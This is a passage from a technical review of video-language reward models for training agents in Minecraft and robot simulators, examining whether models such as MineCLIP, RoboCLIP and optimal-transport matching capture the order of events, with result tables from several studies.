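| Hunt Cow | 83.5% | 11.6% | 9% |
| Combat Spider | 80.5% | 82.7% | 11% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the agents' available actions and other parts of the set-up. But with their agents, the success rate on Hunt Cow, the task that most favored the transformer, fell from 83.5% to 11.6%, while the rate on Shear Sheep rose from 12.1% to 73.2%. Success evidently depends heavily on how the agent learns, so a difference between two rewards in a single set-up is weak evidence about what either reward represents.

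Ordinary CLIP never succeeded on any of these four tasks in the original experiment. In Chen and colleagues' version, it beat MineCLIP on three, including Combat Spider, where it scored 59% against MineCLIP's 11%. Their test was small, with three seeds and five episodes per seed, and they warn that their MineCLIP results are not comparable with the original results. Their version also lacked the chance correction, which may have hurt performance, since agents did badly without it in the original experiment.

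Chen and colleagues also showed each model pairs of images and tested whether it could pick the one closer to the goal. MineCLIP was right 39% to 56% of the time, about as good as guessing. The researchers attribute such results to the difficulty CLIP-based models have with multi-step interactions and changes over time. A choice between two still images can't test that explanation, but the scores suggest that MineCLIP is poor at recognising small amounts of progress.

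### CLIP4MC

Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives about equally high rewards whenever the target is in view, whether or not the agent is getting closer to completing the task. In their chicken-hunting task, agents trained with the released model tended to keep looking at the sky, and none killed a chicken. Their model, CLIP4MC, keeps MineCLIP's transformer, 16-frame window and Direct formula, but changes the training data and method.

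The new data came from the same collection of YouTube videos. Jiang and colleagues produced better transcripts with speech-recognition software, searched them for game terms and took a 16-second clip around each match. They divided each clip into three segments and kept the one that best matched the words. They selected 640,000 of the 1.28 million candidates, preferring clips in which the creature or object mentioned in the transcript took up a large part of the picture.

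Cutting the clips into segments may make it harder for a model to learn about order. Jiang and colleagues cut them because many clips contain several activities, such as chopping down a tree and then switching between items. When the transcript describes only one activity, the others add noise. But a model could learn what "first" and "then" look like from these same clips, because they show one event after another.

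The change in training concerns the target's size. As an agent approaches a cow, the cow fills more of the picture, so Jiang and colleagues used its size as a stand-in for how much of the task was complete. During training, they sometimes replaced a matching clip with a random one from the same batch. If the target covers a share a of the image, the probability of a swap is

0.5 × max(0, 1 − a/0.02)

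The chance of a swap is 25% when the target covers 1% of the image and zero when it covers 2% or more. The model therefore learns to give lower similarity scores to clips with small targets. Over 5,000 steps of a cow hunt, the correlation between reward and rescaled target size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the released MineCLIP.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the MineCLIP architecture on the cleaned data without swaps, which separates the effect of cleaning the data from the effect of the swaps. The table gives success rates over four seeds.

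| Task | Released MineCLIP | Cleaned data | Cleaned data and swaps (CLIP4MC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

Cleaner data helped somewhat, and the swaps helped more. The differences were smaller on milking, shearing and combat, where the released model already did fairly well. The hunting results are uncertain because several of the MineCLIP figures have standard errors of around 10 percentage points. Independent confirmation is also hard to get. Chen and colleagues left CLIP4MC out of their comparison because the trained model was not public.

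These gains don't come from representing order, because the size measure is computed from individual frames. An agent that approaches a cow and then backs away sees the same sizes as one that backs away and then approaches. CLIP4MC helps a hunting agent judge distance, which is useful because the agent has to get close before it can strike. For the two buttons, it would favour standing close to whichever button the instruction mentioned. Jiang and colleagues also note that target size doesn't help with tasks like digging a hole, since there is no hole to measure until the agent has dug one.

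### Splitting tasks with several steps

Several later Minecraft systems give MineCLIP one short goal at a time. *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (2024) uses it on five tasks with prompts such as "Cut a tree" and "Obtain water". *RL-GPT* (2024) combines MineCLIP's 16-frame reward with a reward for approaching the target.

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses MineCLIP to train policies for the subgoals of longer tasks. The agent gets a reward of 1 for obtaining the required item. It also gets a MineCLIP reward, but only when the score, averaged over 50 steps, reaches a new high for the episode. This reward depends on the whole episode through the stored high, so the agent can't keep collecting it for the same view. But the stored high doesn't record which events produced it, so it can't be used to check whether they happened in the right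 order.

*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed example of splitting a task. Its system, Plan4MC, divides Minecraft tasks into skills for finding things, handling them and crafting new items. For instance, "milk a cow" becomes finding a cow and then collecting the milk. Yuan and colleagues trained some of the handling skills with MineCLIP rewards and a reward for success. They found that MineCLIP did not sufficiently encourage more complicated behaviour, so for combat they added rewards for approaching and hitting the enemy.

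A separate planner sets the order of the skills. Yuan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list what each skill uses up, what else it requires and what it produces. A stone pickaxe, for example, uses up three cobblestones and two sticks and requires a crafting table nearby. The researchers checked the 55 skills against a Minecraft database and corrected six mistakes. Given a target item, the planner works backwards through these requirements until it reaches things the agent already has or can go and find. It makes a new plan after every skill, so if the agent fails to get wool for a bed, the planner can send it to find a sheep again.

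Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on 40 tasks in four groups and compared it with an agent trained on each whole task using the MineCLIP reward.

| Task group | Whole task with MineCLIP | Plan4MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees and making simple items | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Mining stone | 2.6% | 29.3% |
| Mining ore | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Animals, food and related items | 17.1% | 32.0% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the low scores in the middle column to the difficulty of exploration, because breaking a block takes many attacks in a row and an agent acting at random rarely manages this during a long task. The experiment doesn't show that MineCLIP's short window caused the low scores. The agent in that column also received help with the sequence, since the training code carried out each crafting action for it whenever the planner called for one.

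The goal of each of the 40 tasks in Plan4MC is a particular item or object, and the game's rules prevent many wrong orders. For example, an agent without planks can't make a wooden pickaxe, whatever its reward. Plan4MC therefore shows that MineCLIP can help with parts of a long task when a planner arranges them, but it does not test a task where the agent could do the same steps in the wrong order and still get the same result.

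Fan and colleagues suggested a different way of splitting a task. They used GPT-3, a language model, to write step-by-step guides for some MineDojo tasks and proposed giving MineCLIP one step at a time as its goal, but did not include this in their experiments. For the buttons, the goal would first be "press the red button" and then "press the blue button", so each press could fit within a 0.8-second window. The system would still need to detect the first press and remember it after the button sprang back.

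## Matching a whole episode to a demonstration with RoboCLIP

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats an entire episode as one video, so both button presses can contribute to the same score and no outside system has to keep track of the first. It aims to train a robot from a single example of a task, which can be a sentence, a recording of the robot, or a video of a person doing something similar in another room. When the example is a video, RoboCLIP is a form of demonstration matching, which rewards an agent for how similar its episode is to a recorded example.

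### One score for the whole episode

Each episode in these experiments produces 128 images. S3D, the video model behind the reward, learned from clips of 32 frames, so RoboCLIP first reduces the episode to 32 frames. If these are equally spaced, it keeps one image in four, and a button press that lasts three images or fewer can disappear. S3D's video encoder then turns the 32 frames into a single vector z_v. The task description becomes a second vector z_d, using the text encoder for a sentence and the video encoder for a demonstration. The reward is

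r_t = 0 at every step before the last

r_T = z_d · z_v at the last step

Because the reward comes only once, an agent can't collect more of it by holding the red button down for longer, as it could with a summed frame score. Every episode has the same length, so discounting shrinks the final reward by the same factor for either order of presses. But the agent gets only one number for 128 actions and has to discover by trial and error which of them helped.

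The scalar product z_d · z_v equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors multiplied by both their lengths, so the score depends on the length of the episode's vector as well as its direction. If the demonstration vector has length 1, an episode vector of length 4 with a cosine of 0.5 scores 2.0, while one of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8. The second episode gets the lower reward even though its vector is closer in direction to the demonstration's.

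### How order can survive in S3D

S3D is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over its input to detect local patterns. *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2017) developed it from an earlier network, I3D, whose filters each cover an image patch across several neighbouring frames. S3D splits such a filter into two steps, the first covering a patch within one frame and the second combining the results at the same position in neighbouring frames.

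The second step can detect direction. Suppose a filter gives three successive frames the weights −1, 0 and 1. If the brightness at some point rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the filter's output is 2, and if the frames are reversed, it is −2. The average brightness is 1 in both cases, so averaging the frames would not distinguish them.

The network's last steps discard some of this information. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Laptev and colleagues, 2019) describes the version trained to match video with text. For a 32-frame clip, the last convolutional layer outputs a 6-by-6 grid of vectors for each of four time slots. The network averages all these vectors into one, which a final layer reduces to 512 numbers.

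Each layer of filters works on the output of the layer before, so a slot depends partly on frames outside its own quarter of the video. If it depended only on its own quarter, swapping two quarters would not change the average, just as swapping MineCLIP's windows does not change their sum. Because of this overlap, some information about which press came first can reach the final vector, though it may have little effect on the score.

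Xie and colleagues trained I3D, a network of this kind, on videos in their normal order and then tested it on videos played backwards. They did this with Kinetics, which contains YouTube clips of 400 kinds of activity, and with Something-something, which contains short clips with labels such as "Pushing something from left to right". The table shows the percentage of clips that each network labelled correctly.

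| Network | Kinetics, normal | Kinetics, reversed | Something-something, normal | Something-something, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 71.1 | 71.1 | 45.8 | 15.2 |
| Same design without filters over time | 67.0 | 67.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 |

Filters over time can represent direction, but a network may not need its filters to represent it. I3D did equally well on Kinetics when the videos were reversed. Xie and colleagues did not report this test for S3D, though S3D slightly outperformed I3D on Something-something, with 47.3% correct.

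RoboCLIP's version of S3D learned from HowTo100M, a collection of more than 100 million short clips from narrated instructional videos. Miech and colleagues paired clips of 3.2 seconds with up to 16 words of narration. About half of the clips in the collection do not match their narration, because people often describe an action before or after they do it. The training method therefore accepts several nearby narrations as possible matches. For a clip x with a set P of nearby narrations and a set N of mismatched pairs, it maximises

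log [ Σ_P exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (Σ_P exp(f(x) · g(y)) + Σ_N exp(f(x′) · g(y′))) ]

where f and g are the video and text encoders. A high score for any one of the nearby narrations is enough to make the fraction large. This helps with badly timed narration, but it also allows the model to match a clip with words about the previous or next step. That probably weakens what it learns about sequence.

The text encoder's output does not depend on word order. The encoder turns each word into a list of 2,048 numbers, keeps the largest value at each position in the list across all the words, and reduces the result to 512 numbers. Reordering the words does not change the largest values, so "press red then blue" and "press blue then red" produce the same vector, and any given episode gets the same reward under both instructions. With this encoder, only a video demonstration can specify which button comes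 first.

### Training robots with one example

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP with sentence descriptions, such as "robot pushing red button", on three of MetaWorld's simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. They compared it with GAIL and AIRL, which learn a reward by training a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's. GAIL and AIRL each received one demonstration, recorded as the exact state of the simulator at each step. Before any training on the true reward, RoboCLIP's agents earned more than twice as much true reward as the other agents on all three tasks.

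RoboCLIP was tested with video demonstrations in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm moves a kettle, slides open one cabinet and opens a hinged one. Its agents learned all three tasks from one recording each, while the GAIL and AIRL agents generally never touched the objects. In further MetaWorld tests, the demonstrations were videos of an animated hand pressing a button, an animated hand opening a drawer and a person opening a fridge. RoboCLIP again did better than the other methods.

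These results are impressive given so little information about the task, but Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then used the true reward to pick the best version of each agent. Without a true reward, a person would have to watch the agents and decide when to stop training. None of the tasks has an ordered goal, because the final position of the kettle, door or drawer is enough to judge success.

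The robots' movements are the best sign that RoboCLIP uses more than the end of the video. In the sliding-cabinet demonstration, the arm made a wide circular swipe. The trained agent made a similar swipe, missed the cabinet and adjusted its position to reach the handle. The hinged-cabinet demonstration included an unusual twist of the wrist. The agent copied the twist, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

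An open cabinet looks the same whether or not the robot twisted its wrist, so a last-frame score would give the agent no reason to copy the twist. Sontakke and colleagues conclude that S3D encodes motion, even in a simulated kitchen that looks unlike its training videos. This is plausible, but the individual frames also show the wrist at unusual angles. A model that averaged the frames, ignoring their order, could reward the same poses. An experiment would have to compare the twist with its reverse to show that order matters.

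Sontakke and colleagues also edited a demonstration by doing arithmetic on its vector. They took the vector of a video of a robot pushing a red button, subtracted the vector of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". An agent trained with the resulting vector closed a drawer better than one trained with a sentence. This method can't reverse the order of two button presses, because replacing red with blue and blue with red means subtracting both colours and adding both back, which leaves the original vector.

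### The comparison with CLIP

To test whether a video model was necessary, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP. The reward was the similarity CLIP computed between the last image of each episode and a sentence. This gave no useful training signal, and the agents performed very poorly. The researchers suggest that CLIP recognises the objects but has no information about how the scene changes or whether the robot is completing the task.

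The experiment supports using S3D over this particular version of CLIP, but it can't show that order made the difference:

- CLIP received one image, while S3D received 32. Extra images can help even if the model ignores their order.
- The two models learned from different data, photographs with captions in one case and instructional videos in the other.
- CLIP compared the image with a sentence, while the main kitchen experiment compared the episode with a video from the same simulated kitchen.

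The last difference may matter most. A recording from the same kitchen shares its colours, camera angle and robot with the episode, so matching the two is easier than matching an image with words. As with MineCLIP, a shuffle test would be more informative. If agents learned equally well from a demonstration with its 32 frames shuffled, frame order could not explain RoboCLIP's success.

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) later tested the text version on three other MetaWorld tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. It performed poorly on all three. They used code from RoboCLIP's developers but a different learning algorithm, and they moved the camera and started the gripper close to the object. The results are consistent with the original ones, since Sontakke and colleagues had also found that agents trained from sentences sometimes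 reached the object without finishing harder tasks.

These failures can't be due to order, because a single image is enough to judge each of the three tasks. In their own method, Wang and colleagues ask a large vision-language model which of two still images is closer to the goal, then train a reward on its answers. This method beat RoboCLIP on every task. A reward from a whole video can therefore be worse than one from single images when the model matches the video with the sentence poorly.

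### Matching frame by frame

RoboCLIP reduces each video to 512 numbers before comparing it with another. This lets it compare a video of a robot with one of a human hand, but the comparison can't use any information about order that the encoder discards. Another method keeps the frames separate and matches the agent's frames with those of the demonstration. How order affects the reward then depends on the matching rule, which a designer can inspect and change.

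Optimal transport is a common way to do this. *Watch and Match* (2022) used it to train agents by imitation, with a cost based on the cosine between images. Suppose the agent's episode and the demonstration each have T frames. The cost c(i, j) of matching the agent's frame i with the demonstration's frame j is 1 minus the cosine of their vectors, so identical frames cost nothing. Every frame carries a weight of 1/T, and μ(i, j) is the amount of weight matched between the two frames. The method chooses μ to minimise the total cost

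Σ_i Σ_j c(i, j) μ(i, j)

subject to the condition that every frame in both videos has its full weight matched. The agent's reward at step i is the negative of that frame's share of the cost:

r_i = −Σ_j c(i, j) μ(i, j)

Because every demonstration frame needs a match, the agent can't do well by repeating one good-looking frame. But the matches can occur in any order. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that if the demonstration stays in one state and then moves to another, an agent that moves to the second state and then returns to the first can match it perfectly.

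Two methods add order by changing the matching rule. Temporal Optimal Transport, by Fu and colleagues, matches frame i in one video with frame j in the other only if they are at most k steps apart. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORCA, which instead rewards the agent for covering the demonstration's frames in order.

A demonstration with three frames is enough to compare these ideas. The frames show the red button down, both buttons up ("rest"), and the blue button down. Suppose the penalty is 0 for matching two pictures of the same scene and 1 for matching pictures of different scenes. A simplified rule for ordered coverage keeps a pointer to the next scene in the demonstration and moves it forward only when the agent reaches that scene.

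| Episode | Cost of unordered matching | Cost with matches at most one step apart | Scenes covered in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, rest, blue | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Blue, rest, red | 0 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 |
| Red, rest, red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 of 3 |
| Rest, rest, rest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

Unordered matching penalises the agent for pressing red twice or doing nothing, which a sum of frame scores can fail to do. But it gives the reversed episode the maximum score, because it matches the agent's first frame with the demonstration's last, and the agent's last with the demonstration's first, without penalty.

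The one-step limit rules out these matches, so the first and last frames of the reversed episode must match different scenes, with a penalty of one third each. Under ordered coverage, the bookmark starts at red and doesn't move until the agent's last frame, which is too late to match the other two scenes.

### What the added order achieves

Temporal Optimal Transport includes a second change. To compare two frames, Fu and colleagues also compare the frames that follow them:

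c(i, j) = average over h = 0, 1, 2 of [1 − cos(f(o_{i+h}), f(e_{j+h}))]

Here f is an image encoder, o is a frame from the agent and e is a frame from the demonstration. A half-open door that is opening then matches poorly with one that is closing, because the next frames differ.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on nine MetaWorld tasks with two demonstrations each. The goal's position changed between episodes, and the agents received no true reward. The table shows success rates for several tasks and the average over all nine. The middle column shows ADS, a version of optimal transport that adjusts the discount factor as the agent progresses.

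| Task | Unordered matching | ADS | Temporal Optimal Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a basketball over the rim | 76.6% | 42.2% | 94.4% |
| Open a door | 30.2% | 52.0% | 78.4% |
| Push a bottle with a stick | 48.8% | 20.0% | 97.6% |
| Push a cylinder to a target | 7.0% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Average of nine tasks | 35.5% | 35.9% | 61.1% |

The average gain is large, although some of the comparison results varied widely between the five training runs. Removing either the limit on matching times or the comparison of following frames reduced performance in the tasks that Fu and colleagues examined. The time limit mattered more for opening the door, and the frame comparison mattered more for the stick.

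These gains don't show that the method can enforce an ordered goal, because the robot physically has to pick up the stick before it can push the bottle with it. A reward that follows the demonstration's timing can still help the agent learn the early steps, because frames from much later no longer affect the score for those steps. A direct test of whether the method enforces order would require a task like the two buttons, where the robot can easily do the steps in the wrong order.

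Fu and colleagues used a time limit of ten steps, in episodes of 125 or 175 steps. When the agent reverses the order of the presses, this limit prevents its red press from matching the demonstration's red press if the presses are more than ten steps apart, but can still allow the match if they are closer together. A tighter limit would enforce more of the order, but it would also require the agent to follow the demonstration's timing more closely.

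Some failures had nothing to do with order. In one task, the robot had to move a brown block into a hole. The trained arm followed the demonstrated path to the right place but without the block, which resembles closing the drawer without putting the object inside. The block is close in colour to the table, so the image encoder sometimes misses it. No matching rule can correct the error if the frames with and without the object have nearly the same vectors.

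### When the agent is slower or uses another order

Temporal Optimal Transport assumes that the agent moves at about the same speed as the demonstrator. Suppose the button demonstration has two more frames at rest at the end, giving red, rest, blue, rest, rest. One agent waits for two steps and then presses the buttons in the correct order, producing rest, rest, red, rest, blue. Another starts on time but reverses the presses, producing blue, rest, red, rest, rest. If frames can be matched only when they are at most one step apart, the late but correct episode has a transport cost of 0.6 and the incorrect one has a cost of 0.4, so the incorrect one gets the higher reward.

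Fu and colleagues tested faster demonstrations by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. On the basketball task, success fell from 94.4% with the original to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple speed and 43.8% at quadruple speed. Some of the decline may come from the information lost with the dropped frames. They also tried centring the permitted matches on the most similar demonstration frame up to the current step. This relaxes the timing for an agent that falls behind, and it worked slightly better than the fixed rule.

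Ordered coverage handles delays more easily. The bookmark stays at red while the agent waits, so the late episode still covers red, rest and blue. But the simplified rule has the same gap as the temporal-logic formula for the buttons, because it also gives a full score to the sequence blue, rest, red, rest, blue.

Problems with pace may also explain some failures on longer tasks. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on four MetaWorld tasks and five tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of longer robot tasks. Every agent also received a signal for true success. RoboCLIP and Temporal Optimal Transport both struggled on the longer tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that direct matching fails when the agent moves at a different speed, pauses or corrects a mistake, but they did not test these causes separately.

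Their own reward, RARM, had the best overall results. It cuts one demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and numbers them from 0 to 1 by their position in the video. At each step, it finds the clip that best matches the agent's latest frames. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and further along than any earlier match. The agent can pause without losing progress and can't collect repeated rewards for the same clip. RARM's training also uses clips played backwards as examples of mismatches, so the model learns to distinguish forward from reversed motion.

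The method could still mismeasure progress on the button task because the robot is at rest at both the start and the end of the demonstration. A clip of the waiting robot might match the final clip best. Recorded progress would then jump to 1 before the robot had pressed anything, and no later action could earn a reward. The model can detect which way the arm is moving within five frames, but this doesn't help when the arm is still.

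A demonstration also shows only one order, even when several are acceptable. If the task is to press both buttons in either order, unordered matching correctly accepts blue-then-red after a demonstration of red-then-blue, but a time limit or ordered coverage penalises it. The recording doesn't show whether the demonstrator pressed red first because the task required it or because red was closer.

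More demonstrations can help if the reward treats them as alternatives. Temporal Optimal Transport compares the episode with each demonstration and uses the one that gives the highest total reward, so one recording of each order would cover the two buttons. Covering five independent steps this way would take 120 recordings, one for each possible order.

RoboCLIP combines demonstrations less effectively. Adding the scores for two demonstrations with vectors z_1 and z_2 is the same as matching the episode with the sum of their vectors:

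z_1 · z_v + z_2 · z_v = (z_1 + z_2) · z_v

The summed vector may not correspond to any successful episode. Sontakke and colleagues suspect this kind of blending explains why their agents learned better from one demonstration than from several.

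## How video-text models come to ignore frame order

S3D's filters can detect direction, but a network learns to use such filters only if that lowers its training loss. Most video-text models learn by contrastive training, in which they match clips to captions. They can usually do this by recognising objects and places.

### Why the wrong captions are too easy

Li, Min and colleagues (2023), in *SViTT*, trained a video-text model partly with the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP. A batch contains B clips with vectors x_1, …, x_B and their captions with vectors y_1, …, y_B. The loss for clip i is

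loss_i = −log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ) ]

The sum is over all captions in the batch, and τ is a temperature. The loss for a clip is close to zero when its own caption scores far above the others, so what the model has to learn depends on the other captions.

Suppose a batch contains four clips with these captions:

- "a robot presses the red button before the blue button"
- "a dog catches a frisbee on a beach"
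- "a woman chops onions"
- "a train arrives at a station"

A model that averages its frames can match all four clips to their captions, because only one clip shows any buttons. If x · y / τ is 5 for the right caption and 0 for each wrong one, the loss for the button clip is about 0.02. Learning which button came first could lower this loss by at most 0.02.

Now add a clip with the same frames in reverse and the caption "a robot presses the red button after the blue button". An order-blind video encoder gives both button clips the same vector. Call its scaled similarity to the "before" caption a and to the "after" caption b. The other three captions contribute almost nothing, so the losses for the two clips are roughly

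log(1 + e^(b−a)) and log(1 + e^(a−b))

Any change that lowers one loss raises the other. Their sum is smallest when a = b, and each loss is then log 2, or about 0.69. The model then gives each caption a probability of one half, and further training can't help until the video encoder gives the clips different vectors. The text encoder must also give the captions different vectors, because a equals b whenever the caption vectors are the same.

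The extra clip matters as much as the extra caption. Without it, the "after" caption would appear only as a wrong answer, and the model could learn to score that caption low with every clip, regardless of frame order.

Such pairs rarely appear in the same batch in ordinary training. Li, Min and colleagues used 2.5 million clips from the WebVid collection, in batches of 336 for their eight-frame model. Even if a clip had an exact reversed copy in the collection, the chance of both being in the same random batch would be about 0.013% per pass through the data, or roughly 1 in 750 over ten passes. Looser opposites, such as clips of a door opening and a door closing, would share a batch more often, but they usually show different doors and rooms as well.

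The captions make the problem worse. Li, Min and colleagues found that many WebVid clips show only simple motions, such as running or talking, and that the captions often correspond to the static background. Their model had two other training tasks. One compared each clip with a randomly chosen wrong caption, which has the same weakness. The other was to fill in missing words, which could require frame order for a word like "before" but doesn't for most words.

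This explains why a model can do well in training without using order. It doesn't prove that the model ignores order, since motion might still help it recognise some actions.

### The early measurements

In 2022, Lei, Berg and Bansal's *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* and Buch and colleagues' *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* showed that models using single images could do surprisingly well on video tasks. Lei and colleagues' model, Singularity, can search a video collection using one frame from each video. In figures that Li, Min and colleagues collected, it ranked the right video first for 28.4% of captions on MSR-VTT, a common search benchmark, compared with 23.2% to 25.9% for three earlier models that used four or eight frames.

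Some of that lead came from the training data. When Li, Min and colleagues retrained Singularity on WebVid clips alone, it scored 21.1% with one frame and 24.4% with four. The extra frames helped, but they can do so just by showing more of the scene.

A shuffle test separates the two by comparing a model's results on frames in their true order with its results on the same frames shuffled. Li, Min and colleagues ran this test on Singularity and two versions of SViTT. Each search score below is the mean of the rates at which the right video ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten. The other scores are from ActivityNet-QA, a set of questions about videos of human activities.

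| Model | Something-something search, true order | Shuffled | ActivityNet-QA, true order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 66.6 | 66.3 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| SViTT, dense | 66.1 | 64.9 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| SViTT, sparse | 69.3 | 65.8 | 43.2 | 42.3 |

Singularity's search score rose 7.7 points, from 58.9 to 66.6, when it used four frames instead of one. Shuffling the frames lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the gain came from having more frames rather than from their order. Singularity encodes each frame separately and combines the results at the end, much as MineCLIP does. Li, Min and colleagues concluded that combining them this late fails to capture how things move between frames.

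SViTT compares small image patches across frames from the first layer onwards. Its sparse version also drops patches that seem uninformative, mostly background, and its developers suspect that this is why it reacts more to shuffling. Shuffling the frames removes its lead over Singularity in the search test, but it keeps 95% of its score, so it still relies mostly on what the frames show.

These drops look small beside the result for I3D, which lost two-thirds of its accuracy on Something-something when Xie and colleagues played the clips backwards. I3D was choosing a label, which is a different task, but reversal is also a harder test than shuffling. A clip of someone pushing a cup to the right, played backwards, shows the cup moving left, so a different label fits better. A shuffled clip shows neither movement clearly, so the original caption may still be the best match.

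Two projects in 2023 tested video-text models on opposites. *Paxion* gave models a caption and had them choose between a clip and its reverse. It also gave them a clip and had them choose between its caption and one with the opposite verb. The models did little better than guessing. Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek, in *Test of Time*, tested "before" and "after" and found that existing models struggled. They then trained one of these models, VideoCLIP, a little further, using pairs with the events in the wrong order as mismatches. This helped most on tasks that depended heavily on time, which fits the explanation based on easy captions.

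### Models that answer in words

Many newer video models generate text instead of a similarity score. *What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an image encoder such as CLIP processes the frames and a further layer converts the results into inputs for a language model. The language model receives the frames in sequence, so it could use their order. But it has also learned how familiar activities usually go, so it can answer without using the video.

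Ahn and colleagues tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on instructional videos with three to six events. The models had to put descriptions of the events in the order the video showed. On two collections of normal videos, they got the whole order right 25% to 41% of the time. After the researchers rearranged the events in the videos, this fell to between 1.7% and 2.7%.

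Ahn and colleagues showed GPT-4o a video of someone arranging stones and pine needles, lighting the needles and then looking at the ashes. GPT-4o gave the correct order, but it gave the same answer after they swapped the first and last events. When models got a video right in the original order and wrong after the swap, they had given the same answer both times in 78% to 93% of cases.

The same models did much better when the events had no familiar order. Ahn and colleagues built a second test, VECTOR, by joining unrelated clips, such as someone swimming and someone eating spaghetti. The table shows how often each model listed all the events in the right order.

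| | Four clips | Eight clips |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 59% |
| Best of eight open models | 23% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o could therefore follow the order of four distinct scenes, but with a familiar procedure it usually gave the expected order instead of the one shown. This is a serious weakness in a reward, because if a robot gave a patient medicine before reading the dosage, a model with this bias might still report that the robot read the dosage first.

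Shuffling the frames does affect more recent models, at least on questions about fast events. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events, most lasting a second or less. They shuffled the frames for three models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after shuffling.

| Question | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-30B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
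| Whether an event happened | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17.8 → 18.5 | 32.6 → 34.1 |
| How many times | 21.4 → 11.0 | 14.2 → 10.8 | 17.2 → 8.1 |
| What the action looked like | 34.7 → 26.3 | 23.7 → 22.1 | 31.2 → 28.6 |
| What resulted from it | 30.6 → 24.7 | 16.5 → 11.8 | 27.1 → 23.5 |
| All questions | 27.3 → 19.4 | 17.8 → 15.4 | 24.4 → 19.2 |

The overall drops range from 2.4 to 7.9 points. Because the models answered few questions correctly to begin with, these drops amount to 29% of Qwen's original score, 21% of Gemma's and 13% of InternVL's.

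The results by question type are more informative than the overall figure. Shuffling did not lower scores on questions about whether something happened, since one frame can show that. Scores on counting questions fell the most, by about half for two of the models. To count presses of a spring-loaded button, a model has to know which frames were next to each other. Five frames in the order up, down, up, down, up show two presses, but the same frames in the order up, up, down, down, up show one long press.

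Liu and colleagues also removed the frames showing the important event for a subset of 300 questions. Scores fell by 7.7 to 15 points, so the models were using the video. In a separate check on three open models at eight frames per second, reviewers judged that the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

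A third set of results appears to show almost no effect of frame order. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video–Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested four open models on questions about simulated collisions and real videos, before and after further training with reinforcement learning. Each model answered with eight frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, and with no frames. In 38 of 41 combinations of model, training and test set, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of the true order included zero.

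The no-frames condition shows that the models used the video. On the collision questions, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 16.2% with no frames and 67.6% with shuffled frames. Showing the frames in order did not improve its score, which was 66.7%.

Sadhu and Cooper caution that these intervals don't prove that order has no effect. The intervals' median width was 10.2 points, or about 5 points either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed an advantage the size of InternVL's in *Moment-Video*. The three intervals that excluded zero all favoured the true order and came from Qwen3-VL-4B. The clearest was for collisions, where the true order had an advantage of 12.4 points after training on questions with known answers. But about two of 41 such intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this.

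### Reward models for generated video

Companies that build video generators also use video-language rewards. A reward model scores a generated clip on its quality and how well it fits the prompt, and the company trains the generator to raise that score. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine of these reward models detect specific faults. It used 8,000 pairs of clips, each with an original and a version made worse by one deliberate change.

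Temporal Shuffle, one of the changes, cuts a five-second clip into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in place. The test used the 1,000 clips with the most motion so that the damage would be visible. People preferred the original in all 45 pairs they judged. The best reward model, VideoReward, ranked the original higher in 60.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Two general models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 58.9% and 57.1%.

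Some reward models had accuracy far below 50%, mainly because they often gave both clips the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. With ties excluded, the nine models' accuracy ranged from 43.0% to 61.0%. The same models were much better at spotting a clip from a weaker generator, where the best reached 89.6%.

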